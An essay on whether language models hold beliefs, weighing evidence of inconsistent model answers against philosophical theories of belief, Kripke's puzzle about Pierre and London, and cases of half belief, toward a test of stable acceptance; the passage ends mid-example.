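# Do Language Models Believe Things? Stable Acceptance as a Test of Belief

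## What it means to say that a language model believes something

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a passage will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People say that these models know things, think things and are wrong about things, much as they say of one another. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such statements are ever literally true. Part of the difficulty is that a model can give conflicting answers to what looks like the same question. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can say which country Rashed Al Shashai comes from, Saudi Arabia, if the question is in Arabic. If the question is in English or Swahili, it consistently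 fails.

Does that model believe that Al Shashai comes from Saudi Arabia? Its answer in Arabic suggests that it does, since a lucky guess seems unlikely. But its failures in English and Swahili count against this, and they are too consistent to dismiss easily as slips. One could say that the model believes it in Arabic, but it isn't obvious what that means, since the fact is about where a man comes from and not about Arabic.

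Conflicts of this kind also arise within one language, and in fairly strong models. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to reword factual questions so that they keep their meaning but models tend to get them wrong. They then took questions that OpenAI's GPT-5 had answered correctly, reworded each one once, and asked GPT-5 again. It got between 4.5 and 9.9 percent of them wrong, depending on the set of questions.

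### Believing, disbelieving and having no view

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday English, where "I believe the shop is open" usually signals some doubt and "I believe in God" signals conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk.

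People believe propositions, which are what sentences express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. Belief is one of several attitudes to a proposition. Ahmed may hope that a distant star system hosts intelligent life, while somebody else fears or doubts it. The Al Shashai case is awkward because the Arabic and English questions are about the same proposition, so if the model has an attitude to that proposition, one would expect it to show up in the answers to both.

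A person can fail to believe something in several ways. Someone convinced that Al Shashai comes only from Egypt disbelieves that he comes from Saudi Arabia, which means they believe the claim is false. Someone who has considered the question and suspended judgment doesn't believe the claim either, and neither does someone who has never heard of him. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts all three as failing to believe, but only the first is disbelief.

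An accuracy score doesn't distinguish having no belief from having a false one. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) graded answers to SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two OpenAI models had similar accuracy, 19.8 percent for GPT-4o and 15.7 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-4o declined to answer 55.8 percent of the questions and got 24.4 percent wrong, whereas GPT-4.1-mini declined only 4.4 percent and got 79.9 percent wrong. Taken at face value, these results suggest that GPT-4o had no belief about most of the questions and that GPT-4.1-mini had false beliefs about most of them. That reading may be wrong, because developers can train a model to decline more or less often without teaching it any new facts.

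Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that a proposition is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. On the usual account, someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Lotteries suggest that belief is more than high credence. A ticket holder may put the chance of losing at 0.9999 and still regard the matter as open, while believing outright, with less confidence, that their son is at school.

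### Saying it and believing it

To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true. A liar asserts things he doesn't believe, and people can also keep their beliefs to themselves. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong, for example, had every reason not to say so.

Asserting something and believing it are still closely linked, as a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore shows. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it can rain without the speaker noticing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The standard explanation is that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. The first half of the sentence therefore presents her as believing that it is raining, and the second half denies that she does. Someone reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet avoids this conflict because she isn't vouching for what it says.

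Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models are sensitive to this. They asked each model whether a speaker, Robin, makes sense when she says such a sentence sincerely, and again when she is a pupil who has to read the first half off a worksheet and add a comment. The worksheet raised the share of "yes" answers by 40 percentage points on average, and by 53 when the models reasoned step by step before answering. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the gains were 15 and 6 points. So the models distinguish asserting from reading aloud. However, they often name Moore in their written reasoning and apply a remembered rule, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that they have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Being good at spotting the clash in Robin's words evidently doesn't settle whether a model's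 own assertions express any beliefs.

To accept a proposition, in the ordinary sense used here, is to answer yes to it, assert it or otherwise treat it as true. Some philosophers use the word differently, reserving it for a deliberate decision to work on the basis of a claim, as when a scientist adopts a theory without thinking it literally true. It is disputed whether any of a language model's output amounts to acceptance.

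### Beliefs in the background

Most of what a person believes is not on their mind at any given moment. Someone who believes plaid ties are hideous still believes it when they aren't thinking about ties. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while it is in mind and dispositional the rest of the time. A disposition is a tendency to act or react in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt, for example, has the disposition to dissolve in water even while it is dry.

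Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction between occurrent and dispositional attitudes to neural networks, which include language models. A network's weights are the numerical strengths of the connections between its units. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Its activations are the temporary pattern of activity that arises while it processes a particular input. Chalmers suggests that occurrent attitudes would lie in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. When people ask what a model believes, they usually mean the dispositional kind, something true of the model even when nobody is asking it about the subject.

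Nobody can question a model's weights alone. Every question has some wording and context, and these matter because of how the model produces an answer.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, its basic operation is to take a sequence of tokens and compute, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

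$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

Given "To be or not to", a model might assign the highest probability to "be". The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats these steps two hundred times to produce an answer of two hundred tokens.

The program usually picks tokens partly by chance. Suppose that after a question about Al Shashai's country, a model gives "Saudi" a probability of 0.6 and "Egypt" 0.3. If the program samples in proportion to these probabilities, it will start with "Saudi" about six times in ten and with "Egypt" about three times in ten, though neither the model nor the question has changed. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable one, but the answer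 can still vary with the wording of the question. Faghih and colleagues used temperature zero and put each SimpleQA question to GPT-4.1 in several equivalent wordings. The grade differed between wordings for about 30 percent of the questions.

The 0.6 in this example is the probability of a piece of text, not a credence. The same answer could begin with "Saudi", "He" or "Riyadh", and the probabilities of these strings do not add up in any straightforward way to a degree of confidence in the proposition. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that no one has a reliable way to derive a credence from such probabilities.

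A language model answers using only its weights and the text in its prompt, which in a conversation normally includes the earlier turns as well as the latest question. An experiment by Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, shows how much the earlier turns can matter. They took questions that Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had answered correctly, and pressed it with a false correction until it gave in. Then they asked the original question again. In 46 such cases, the model answered correctly 16 times when the prompt contained the whole argument, and 42 times when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment came before the final query. The weights and the final query were the same in both conditions. It would be odd to say that the model had lost the fact in the first condition, and also a little odd to say that it simply believed the fact throughout.

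Training happens in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights so that it better predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but doesn't reliably answer questions, since a plausible continuation of a question may be more questions. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good responses and then adjust it again using human rankings of its answers, which favor helpful and honest ones. In a further stage, many recent models learn to write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer. The model then generates its answer from text that includes this reasoning, though Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the reasoning's logical validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right.

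Some critics argue that a language model believes nothing because it only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference a fallacy. It ignores post-training, which optimizes the model for something other than prediction, and it mistakes the training objective for a full account of what the system does. This seems right, but it only removes a quick argument against belief. Deciding whether models believe things also requires a view of what belief is.

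### Three theories of belief

Dispositionalists hold that to believe a proposition is to have the right pattern of dispositions, including tendencies to say yes to it, to rely on it in making plans and to be surprised if it turns out false. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) defends a version that counts dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. On this version, a creature with only part of the pattern is a borderline believer, so a model can be a borderline believer at most if it has no conscious feelings. Other dispositionalists, such as Ruth Barcan Marcus, require only a disposition to act as if the proposition were true. In the Al Shashai case, a dispositionalist would want many more observations, such as whether the model uses the fact when someone asks it in English to list Saudi artists or to plan an exhibition by country.

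Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett is the best known, hold that a system believes whatever the best rational explanation of its behavior attributes to it. We say that a woman who boards up her windows and stocks up on food believes that a hurricane is coming, because the belief makes sense of what she does, and Dennett thinks there is nothing more to having the belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote him as saying that any system whose behavior this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". An interpretationist would test a language model by checking whether attributing a belief to it helps predict answers not yet seen. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers a framework for such checks and reports that attributing beliefs can be useful, but does not claim that this proves the models have them. On Dennett's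 view, if "it believes the fact but handles English badly" and "it lacks the belief but has picked up some Arabic phrases" explain a model's answers equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it and plays the right role in reasoning and action. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender, thought of these states as sentences in an internal language of thought. Schwitzgebel rejects representationalism but grants in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is probably the dominant view among academic philosophers. To test whether a model believes that Al Shashai comes from Saudi Arabia, representationalists would look in its activations for a pattern that carries this information, perhaps with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect such information.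 They would then alter the pattern and see whether the model's answers change to match, because they don't count information as a belief if it has no effect. On this theory, two models could give the same answers to every question and still differ in what they believe.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that artificial systems can have beliefs fairly easily according to interpretationism and versions of dispositionalism that don't require feelings. They have in mind language models with a written memory and the ability to plan. The Al Shashai case raises the obvious worry about language models without these additions. Millière and Buckner report the objection that outputs which shift from prompt to prompt count against any stable, belief-like state. The objection has force whichever theory one prefers, because unstable answers mean patchy dispositions, are a poor basis for prediction, and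 are at least some evidence against a single inner state behind them all.

One can turn the objection into a test. A subject believes a proposition if it accepts the proposition in nearly all the ordinary circumstances in which the matter comes up, and does not believe it if it accepts it in almost none of them. In the cases between, neither description is right. If questions in Arabic, English and Swahili all count as ordinary circumstances for a multilingual model, then the model that could place Al Shashai only in Arabic is one of these in-between cases.

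## Pierre, who accepts in French what he rejects in English

Philosophers were arguing about a human version of the Al Shashai case long before multilingual models existed. In *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), the philosopher and logician Saul Kripke describes Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French and has never left France. Pierre has heard of a famous distant city that he calls "Londres", and he thinks from what he has heard that it is pretty. So he says, "Londres est jolie."

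Later Pierre moves to a run-down district of London that he and his neighbors rarely leave. None of the neighbors knows French. He picks up English by talking to them, without translating anything, and learns to call the city "London". He assents to "London is not pretty" and has no inclination to assent to "London is pretty". But he takes back nothing he said in French, because he assumes that the ugly city where he lives and the enchanting one he used to hear about are different places.

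Does Pierre believe that London is pretty? Kripke knew of no satisfactory answer. He claimed only that the puzzle is real and that any account of belief must eventually deal with it.

### From assent to belief

We often find out what people believe from what they say. Kripke turns this practice into a rule, the disquotation principle: if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then they believe that p. The name refers to removing the quotation marks around the sentence. Here "p" stands for any ordinary sentence without ambiguity or words like "you", which refer to different people on different occasions. A normal speaker uses words with their standard meanings. Requiring sincerity excludes liars and actors, and requiring reflection excludes people who weren't paying attention to what they said. French has a parallel principle, stated in French, and so does every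 other language.

Under a stronger form of the principle, a normal English speaker who isn't reticent believes that p if, and only if, she is disposed to assent to "p" sincerely and on reflection. So if she isn't disposed to assent, and shyness, secrecy or tact doesn't explain why, she doesn't believe that p.

The last thing needed is the translation principle, that a true sentence stays true when one translates it into another language. From these principles and the story, one can derive a contradiction:

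1. Pierre, a normal French speaker, sincerely and reflectively assents to "Londres est jolie". (The story.)
2. Pierre croit que Londres est jolie. (From 1, by the French disquotation principle.)
3. Pierre believes that London is pretty. (From 2, by the translation principle.)
4. Pierre, now also a normal English speaker, sincerely and reflectively assents to "London is not pretty". (The story.)
5. Pierre believes that London is not pretty. (From 4, by the English disquotation principle.)
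6. Pierre isn't reticent, and has no disposition to assent to "London is pretty". (The story.)
7. Pierre does not believe that London is pretty. (From 6, by the strengthened English principle.)

Lines 3 and 5 give Pierre contradictory beliefs. That is strange, but our description of him is still consistent, since people might have contradictory beliefs. Lines 3 and 7 make the description itself inconsistent, because in them we claim both that he believes something and that he doesn't believe it.

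The second result doesn't require Pierre to think London is ugly. In another version of the story, his neighbors have seen so little of the city that they feel they have no right to an opinion about the whole of it. Pierre feels the same, and in English he says that he has no view. This removes lines 4 and 5 from the argument but leaves lines 3 and 7.

Pierre counts as a normal speaker of both languages, because he understands "Londres" as well as other French people who have never been abroad, and "London" as well as his neighbors. He couldn't work out that the two words name the same city just by thinking harder about them; he would need an atlas or a bilingual friend. By contrast, someone who assents to "Jones is a doctor" but not to "Jones is a physician" has misunderstood a word or should be able to correct himself by thinking about it. Kripke agrees that one can't straightforwardly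 apply the disquotation principle to such a person.

### Four answers

Pierre might believe only that London is not pretty, only that it is pretty, neither, or both. Kripke finds something wrong with each.

It seems wrong to say that Pierre now believes only that London is not pretty, because that would require him to have changed his mind. Before he left France he surely believed that London was pretty, since he was then no different from Marie, a French speaker with no English who sincerely says "Londres est jolie". His later move to England can't change what he believed then. If it could, whether Marie believes today that London is pretty would depend on whether she someday moves to England. Pierre still firmly repeats everything he ever said in French and says that he has given up no belief. He seems to be right, since he has come across nothing in England that he thinks bears on the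 city he calls "Londres".

Suppose instead that he believes only that London is pretty. Then his neighbors express a belief when they say "London is not pretty", and he doesn't, even though he uses the words exactly as they do. Kripke imagines an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French and all his memories of France. He would then be just like his neighbors, and we would have to credit him with their belief. But a shock that only destroys memories can't give anyone a new belief, so he must have had this one already.

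*Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that Pierre holds neither belief, because we have no principled justification for ascribing either to him. This answer has both the difficulties just described. Pierre would have lost a belief without noticing, and he might gain another by forgetting his French.

The remaining answer is that he believes both. Kripke supposes that Pierre is a leading logician who would never let contradictory beliefs pass. We blame people more for contradicting themselves than for being wrong, because anyone can in principle detect a contradiction by thinking. Pierre can't detect this one because, as Kripke puts it, "He lacks information, not logical acumen."

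In a sharper variant of the story, Pierre says in France only that if New York is pretty, Londres is too. He then moves to London and decides that London is not pretty. Anyone who believes both that London is pretty if New York is and that London is not pretty should be able to conclude that New York isn't pretty. But Pierre would be committing a fallacy if he drew that conclusion, since as far as he knows his two premises are about different cities.

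One can describe Pierre as believing that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and that the city he calls "London" is not. Kripke accepts that this description may be complete in its way, but objects that it doesn't answer his question, which is whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Nathan Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, reads Kripke as inclined to think it neither true nor false that Pierre believes this. That idea is easier to assess by comparing Pierre with people who half believe something.

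### One language and one name

It is hard to blame the translation of "Londres est jolie" as "London is pretty", because "Londres" is the French name for London. If we refused to translate "Londres", the best we could do in English would be "Pierre believes that Londres is pretty", which is partly French. We would also have to stop translating other words. Pierre could learn "lapin" from rabbits in France and "rabbit" from rabbits in England, and wonder whether the two words named different but similar species. We then couldn't translate "lapin" as "rabbit" either.

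Kripke also has a version of the puzzle that needs only English. Peter hears about a famous pianist named Paderewski and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later, he hears about a Polish nationalist leader and prime minister named Paderewski. Peter has a low opinion of politicians' musical abilities, so he concludes that there were probably two men of that name, and says of the politician, "Paderewski had no musical talent." In fact there was only one man. By the disquotation principle alone, Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent and also believes that he had none.

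Kripke allows that "Paderewski" may have become ambiguous for Peter, so that his English differs slightly from ours and we have to translate his words into ours to report his beliefs, but he thinks this makes no difference to the puzzle. While Peter had heard only of the pianist, he used the name as other people do, and we could report his beliefs by repeating his words. The same goes for his later use of the name if we set the earlier one aside. We face the same difficulty whether we ask if we may translate Peter's words into ours or if the disquotation principle applies to him. So translation between languages isn't the source of the puzzle, though Pierre's two languages make his mistake easier to make.

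### Two ways of thinking of one city

Kripke arrived at the puzzle through an older dispute about names. John Stuart Mill held that a name only stands for its bearer. On a strict version of this view, "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" express the same proposition, because Superman is Clark Kent. But Lois Lane assents only to the first, and many philosophers concluded that she believes only the first and that Mill was therefore wrong. Sider compares this argument with the one about Pierre in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, a handout for students. The opening steps are nearly identical, except that one of Pierre's sentences is in French. Pierre's case leads to a contradiction without assuming Mill's view, so we can't simply blame that view for the problem in Lois's case.

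Gottlob Frege held that a name has a sense as well as a bearer. The sense is a way of presenting the bearer, and philosophers have usually taken it to be a description. A Fregean can say that Pierre thinks of London in two ways, as the lovely city people talked about in France and as the dismal one outside his window, so his two beliefs have different contents and don't contradict each other. This is an attractive account of how a sensible man could end up in Pierre's position.

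However, the descriptions needn't differ. Suppose that Pierre has never seen England. In France he learned that Londres is the capital of Angleterre and contains le Palais de Buckingham, where the queen lives. Later he learned in English that London is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace, where the queen lives. Someone then shows him a photograph of a miserable street and says in English that it is in London. He can still say that Londres is pretty and London isn't, if he concludes that Angleterre and England are two countries, each with its own queen and palace. The French pronunciation of "Buckingham", which Kripke gives as "Bookeengam", makes this mistake easier. Describing the two countries without using "England" or "Angleterre" may only move the problem to another pair of names, and Kripke sees no convincing reason to expect that further descriptions would eventually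 avoid it.

Many people also use names without attaching an identifying description to them. Asked about Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann, they would call each "a leading physicist" and could not tell from that description whether the names referred to one man or two.

A Fregean could answer that a way of thinking of something needn't be a description. That would meet these objections but leave a problem about how to report Pierre's beliefs. If the French report is true because of Pierre's own way of thinking of Londres, then an English speaker who says "Pierre believes that London is pretty" may not be saying the same thing. Salmon notes that one reply in Frege's spirit has to deny that this English sentence literally translates "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie", which is hard to accept. In an abstract reproduced in The Logic Museum's bibliography of the debate, the philosopher Graeme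 Forbes argues that the puzzle is only about the difficulty others have in reporting a confused person's beliefs, and that a new Fregean theory of such reports can best solve it.

David Lewis also thought the puzzle came from how we understand the reports. In *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, Lewis (1981) accepts that Pierre believes that London is pretty, that he believes that London is not pretty, and that he is consistent. To hold all three, Lewis gives up the natural assumption that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" ascribes to Pierre a belief in the proposition that "London is pretty" expresses.

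Lewis's argument uses a possible world, a complete way that things could have been, in which people make Bristol beautiful and rename it "Londer" after a Sir Ogdred Londer. The French call it "Londres", and Pierre hears them praise it. London, meanwhile, decays into slums, and nobody mentions it to Pierre until he ends up there. To Pierre, everything seems just as it does in the original story. Nothing about this world would surprise him, so none of his beliefs is false in it. But London isn't pretty in this world, so Lewis concludes that Pierre doesn't believe the proposition that London is pretty. He uses a similar world, in which Pierre ends up in a worsened Manchester that has taken the name "London", to argue that Pierre doesn't believe the proposition that London is not pretty either. As *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* puts it, both reports truly describe Pierre, but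 he believes neither proposition.

Lewis argues that whether the Bristol world fits Pierre's beliefs depends on what we mean by the content of a belief. If content depends only on what is in Pierre's head, the Bristol world fits, because his head is in the same state there. If content depends partly on which city his words refer to, the Bristol world doesn't fit, because Pierre believes that London is pretty and in that world it isn't. But in that case part of the contradiction lies outside his head, and we have no reason to expect a logician to notice it. Kripke therefore loses his reason for calling Pierre consistent, and the puzzle disappears.

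This is a good reply, but it concedes a point to the other side. Anyone who thinks that content does depend on the outside world can now say that Pierre has contradictory beliefs and is no less logical for it. Lewis also admits that his own position is unfinished. He rules out one reading of "Pierre believes that London is pretty" but leaves open what the sentence means.

### Believing both

Salmon gives the answer that Kripke rejected, that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't. His case rests on the simple disquotation principle, which he thinks is practically true by definition. A normal French speaker correctly takes "Londres est jolie" to express the proposition that London is pretty, and someone who sincerely assents to a sentence believes the proposition he takes it to express. So Pierre believes that London is pretty, even if he wouldn't recognize this belief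 in English. The strengthened principle has no such support, because someone who believes a proposition may fail to recognize it in a particular sentence and so fail to assent. Without it, line 7 doesn't follow from line 6, and our own description of Pierre is no longer inconsistent.

To explain why Pierre isn't irrational, Salmon introduces guises, which are ways of taking a proposition. Salmón (2023), in *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn't He?* (the same philosopher, now with an accent), analyzes belief like this:

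$$x \text{ believes } p \;\text{ means }\; \exists g\,[\,x \text{ grasps } p \text{ by means of } g \;\wedge\; \mathrm{BEL}(x,p,g)\,]$$

In words, a person believes a proposition if there is at least one guise under which she grasps it and inwardly assents to it. To withhold belief is something else:

$$x \text{ withholds belief from } p \;\text{ means }\; \exists g\,[\,x \text{ grasps } p \text{ by means of } g \;\wedge\; \neg\mathrm{BEL}(x,p,g)\,]$$

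Both can be true of one person and one proposition, as long as the guises are different. Pierre assents to the proposition under the guise he acquired in France but not under the one he acquired in England. The same idea covers the version in which he has no opinion in English. He suspends judgment under his English guise, assenting neither to the proposition nor to its negation, while still believing it under his French guise.

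Guises serve some of the same purposes as Frege's senses, but a belief report doesn't specify a guise. The report is true if there is any suitable guise, so Salmón can translate the report about Pierre from French into English without considering how Pierre thinks of London.

Sean Crawford tried to avoid guises by proposing that to withhold belief is to believe that one doesn't believe. That seems to fit Pierre, who sincerely says in English that he doesn't believe that London is pretty. But Salmón describes someone who sees herself in a large mirror, mistakes her reflection for a stranger, and decides that the stranger doesn't believe some proposition. She now believes that this person, who is in fact her, doesn't believe it, though she may believe it without reservation. To exclude such cases, Crawford would have to require that she think of herself as herself, which is already a guise.

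Kripke's objection that a logician wouldn't hold contradictory beliefs remains. Salmon replies that this is an extra assumption, and less certain than the facts of the story. Contradicting oneself is normally a failure of rationality, but Pierre has a complete excuse. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* describes a similar defense, which compares Pierre to anyone who hasn't noticed a conflict in their beliefs that it would take Sherlock Holmes to deduce. The paper calls this defense plausible but unhelpful. The comparison fails in one respect, because Holmes could deduce the ordinary person's conflict from that person's beliefs, but he couldn't deduce from Pierre's beliefs that London is Londres. Salmon can explain this difference, because on his view what a person can infer depends on guises as well as propositions.

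His answer is consistent and does answer the question. Its drawback is clearer in the case of Lois Lane. If "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" express the same proposition, and she believes it under one guise, then she believes that Clark Kent can fly, which most people would deny. The answer is also of little use for predicting what Pierre will do. Someone who knew only that Pierre believes that London is pretty would expect him to recommend it to tourists, but he wouldn't recommend it to a tourist who asked in English.

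### Belief without assent

The dispositionalist Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that philosophers relied too heavily on assent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus*, she held that the object of a belief is a state of affairs, such as London's being pretty, and that a believer is disposed to do many things besides saying yes to a sentence. Belief doesn't require assent, since animals and infants have beliefs without assenting to anything. Assent doesn't guarantee belief either, since the rest of a person's conduct may show that she doesn't believe what she says. So Marcus, like Salmon, rejects the strengthened principle and the step to line 7.

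Marcus also restricts the simple principle. She argues that nobody can believe something impossible, just as nobody can know something false, so assent to "p" shows belief only when p is possible. It is possible that London is pretty and possible that it isn't, so Pierre has each belief. But London couldn't be both at once, so he doesn't believe the conjunction, even if he says, mixing languages, that Londres is pretty and London is not. Marcus compares this to a lottery, where someone can believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Pierre, unlike a ticket holder, holds his two beliefs outright.

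Marcus defended the claim that nobody believes the impossible by imagining herself as Pierre. On finding out that London was Londres, she would say that she had never believed that one city was both pretty and not pretty, and had been wrong to claim she did, rather than that she had given up the belief. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, finds this unconvincing. People who would say this would presumably also say that they had thought they believed it. But if nobody can believe an impossibility, it is impossible that they believed it, so by Marcus's rule they can't have thought that they did.

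Marcus's other argument is that beliefs guide action. Someone who really believed that London was both pretty and not pretty ought to behave very oddly, and Pierre doesn't. Richard replies that how people act toward a thing depends on whether they encounter it through words, sight or touch, as well as on what they believe about it. He adapts Aesop's fable of the dog that sees its reflection while carrying a piece of meat across a stream on a plank. In his version, the dog puts the meat down on the plank so that it can fetch the piece in the water and carry off both. It plans to leave a piece of meat in one place and pick up the same piece in another, which is impossible but makes sense for a dog that has tasted the meat in its mouth and doesn't recognize the meat it sees. Since Marcus insisted that animals have beliefs, she can't easily dismiss the example as a confusion about sentences.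 In her last paper on the subject, she presented her view as a proposal to revise the concept of belief, and no longer as an account of the concept we have.

Her broader suggestion, to look at what people do as well as what they assent to, doesn't depend on that claim, but it doesn't settle Pierre's case. Someone who believes that London is pretty, and who likes pretty cities, will tend to want to go there. Pierre may well be saving up for a holiday in Londres while he advises his English friends not to waste their money on London.

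## People who half believe something, and the test of stable acceptance

It can be hard to say whether someone believes something even when only one language is involved. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticizes a friend whose daughter takes drugs, and she sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. But when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she feels afraid and suspicious, and she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back.

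Schwitzgebel says that while she is busy with a client's account and isn't thinking about Adam, she is somewhere between believing and not believing that he smokes. We could know everything about her and still be unable to say whether she believes it.

### Beliefs as patterns

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to character traits. Hot-tempered people tend to respond angrily to small provocations, cool off slowly after a fight and get frustrated when they can't have their way. Being hot-tempered is just fitting this pattern well enough. He calls the cluster of dispositions we tend to associate with a trait its dispositional stereotype. He thinks each belief has a stereotype too, and that believing something is matching its stereotype to an appropriate degree.

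The stereotype for the belief that there is beer in the fridge includes behavioral dispositions, such as saying so when asked or going to the fridge when one wants a beer. It also includes experiential dispositions (Schwitzgebel calls them "phenomenal"), such as feeling surprised on finding no beer there, and cognitive ones, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even feeling inward assent to a sentence isn't enough, because people sometimes feel it toward sentences they don't really understand.

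These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Joe may be so stingy with his beer that he offers none to a thirsty guest and won't admit to having any. That doesn't count against his believing the beer is there, because his stinginess excuses the exception. If he denied having beer and wasn't lying, under pressure or confused about the question, we would conclude that he didn't realize it was there. Schwitzgebel doubts that any explicit rule separates excused exceptions from real ones. As a rough guide, he asks whether the exception stays within a narrow range of circumstances or leads us to expect others elsewhere. Joe's exception is narrow, because he will act as if he has beer in his fridge once the guest has gone.

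Some people fit only part of a pattern and have no such excuse. A child studying for a test learns that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. She would get the date right in a quiz, but she wouldn't conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620. Whether to say she believes that the Pilgrims landed in 1620 depends on what we want to know about her. Our purposes affect the most useful way to describe her state of mind, but not the state itself. A description that serves every purpose has to list what she would and wouldn't do. After that, Schwitzgebel says, "There are no further facts to report."

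### Ben and the closed bridge

Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Ben, a thirty-year-old who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realizes at once that he will have to drive a different way. The next morning he drives his usual route and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same the morning after. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he persuades his spouse to fetch the dry cleaning even though his new route goes past the cleaner's.

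Several philosophers have given definite answers about people like Ben. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that he believes the bridge is closed. For them, belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, and something else, which Gendler calls "alief", governs habits and automatic reactions. David Hunter's approach implies that Ben believes the bridge is open. Darrell Rowbottom's implies that he switches between the two beliefs, and Brie Gertler's implies that he holds both at once.

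Zimmerman points out that we wouldn't call such a person ignorant or try to win him over with arguments. Schwitzgebel agrees, but replies that we would also criticize Ben for stupidly thinking the bridge was still open, and might remind him of the evidence that it isn't. We treat him partly as someone who believes the bridge is closed and partly as someone who doesn't. This fits the idea that he is in between believing and not believing, but people who think he has two conflicting beliefs could also explain it.

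If someone asked Ben over dinner, he would say with complete confidence that the bridge was closed, yet morning after morning he drives toward it without hesitating. He isn't simply unsure, because a credence of 0.6 would fit neither his answer nor his driving. The repetition also matters. If he had made the mistake only once, most of us would say that he believed the bridge was closed and had a lapse.

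### A name that fades

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, discuss another of Schwitzgebel's cases, about a university friend named Konstantin. (This Moore is not the G. E. Moore of the puzzle about rain.) At university, his friends recall his name instantly. Twenty years after losing touch with him, one of them usually can't recall it, though she may with effort. She could still correct a close guess or pick the name from a list. After another twenty years, she might let a wrong guess pass, but a list or a vivid story about him might still remind her of his name.

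She doesn't obviously stop believing that his name is Konstantin at any one moment in those forty years, and her confidence doesn't decline smoothly either. Schwitzgebel noticed the same thing with the phone number of his old apartment in Berkeley. Depending on the prompt, he could be very confident that a given number was right or completely uncertain about it.

Moore and Botterill are representationalists, and they think inner states explain such cases better than patterns do. They distinguish failing to store information from failing to access it, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also do in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018). Konstantin's name is still in his friend's memory, but it has become hard to retrieve. Ben's new belief may fail to come to mind when he is half asleep, so he falls back on habit. Or perhaps his old belief that the bridge is the best way to work still controls his driving.

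These explanations add something, because saying that the friend partly fits a pattern doesn't tell us why a list of names helps her. But they don't give a yes-or-no answer to whether she believes that his name is Konstantin. Moore and Botterill distinguish having a stored representation from what the person really believes, and accept that the latter can be vague. Schwitzgebel argues that every leading theory of belief allows for in-between cases, since an inner state can play part of the role of a belief without playing all of it. So we can agree that the friend half believes it without first settling what belief consists of.

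### The test

Powell (2011), in *How to refrain from answering Kripke's puzzle*, turns the idea of half belief into a test by comparing three people's attitudes to the proposition that Susan B. Anthony is dead. (She campaigned for women's right to vote and died in 1906.) Tammy, who clearly believes this, is stably disposed to accept it. If a friend asks whether Anthony is dead, she says yes, and if she realizes that one of her plans requires Anthony to be alive, she drops or changes it. Tim, who clearly doesn't believe that Anthony is dead, is stably disposed not to accept it. He wouldn't say yes to the friend, and he wouldn't immediately change such a plan.

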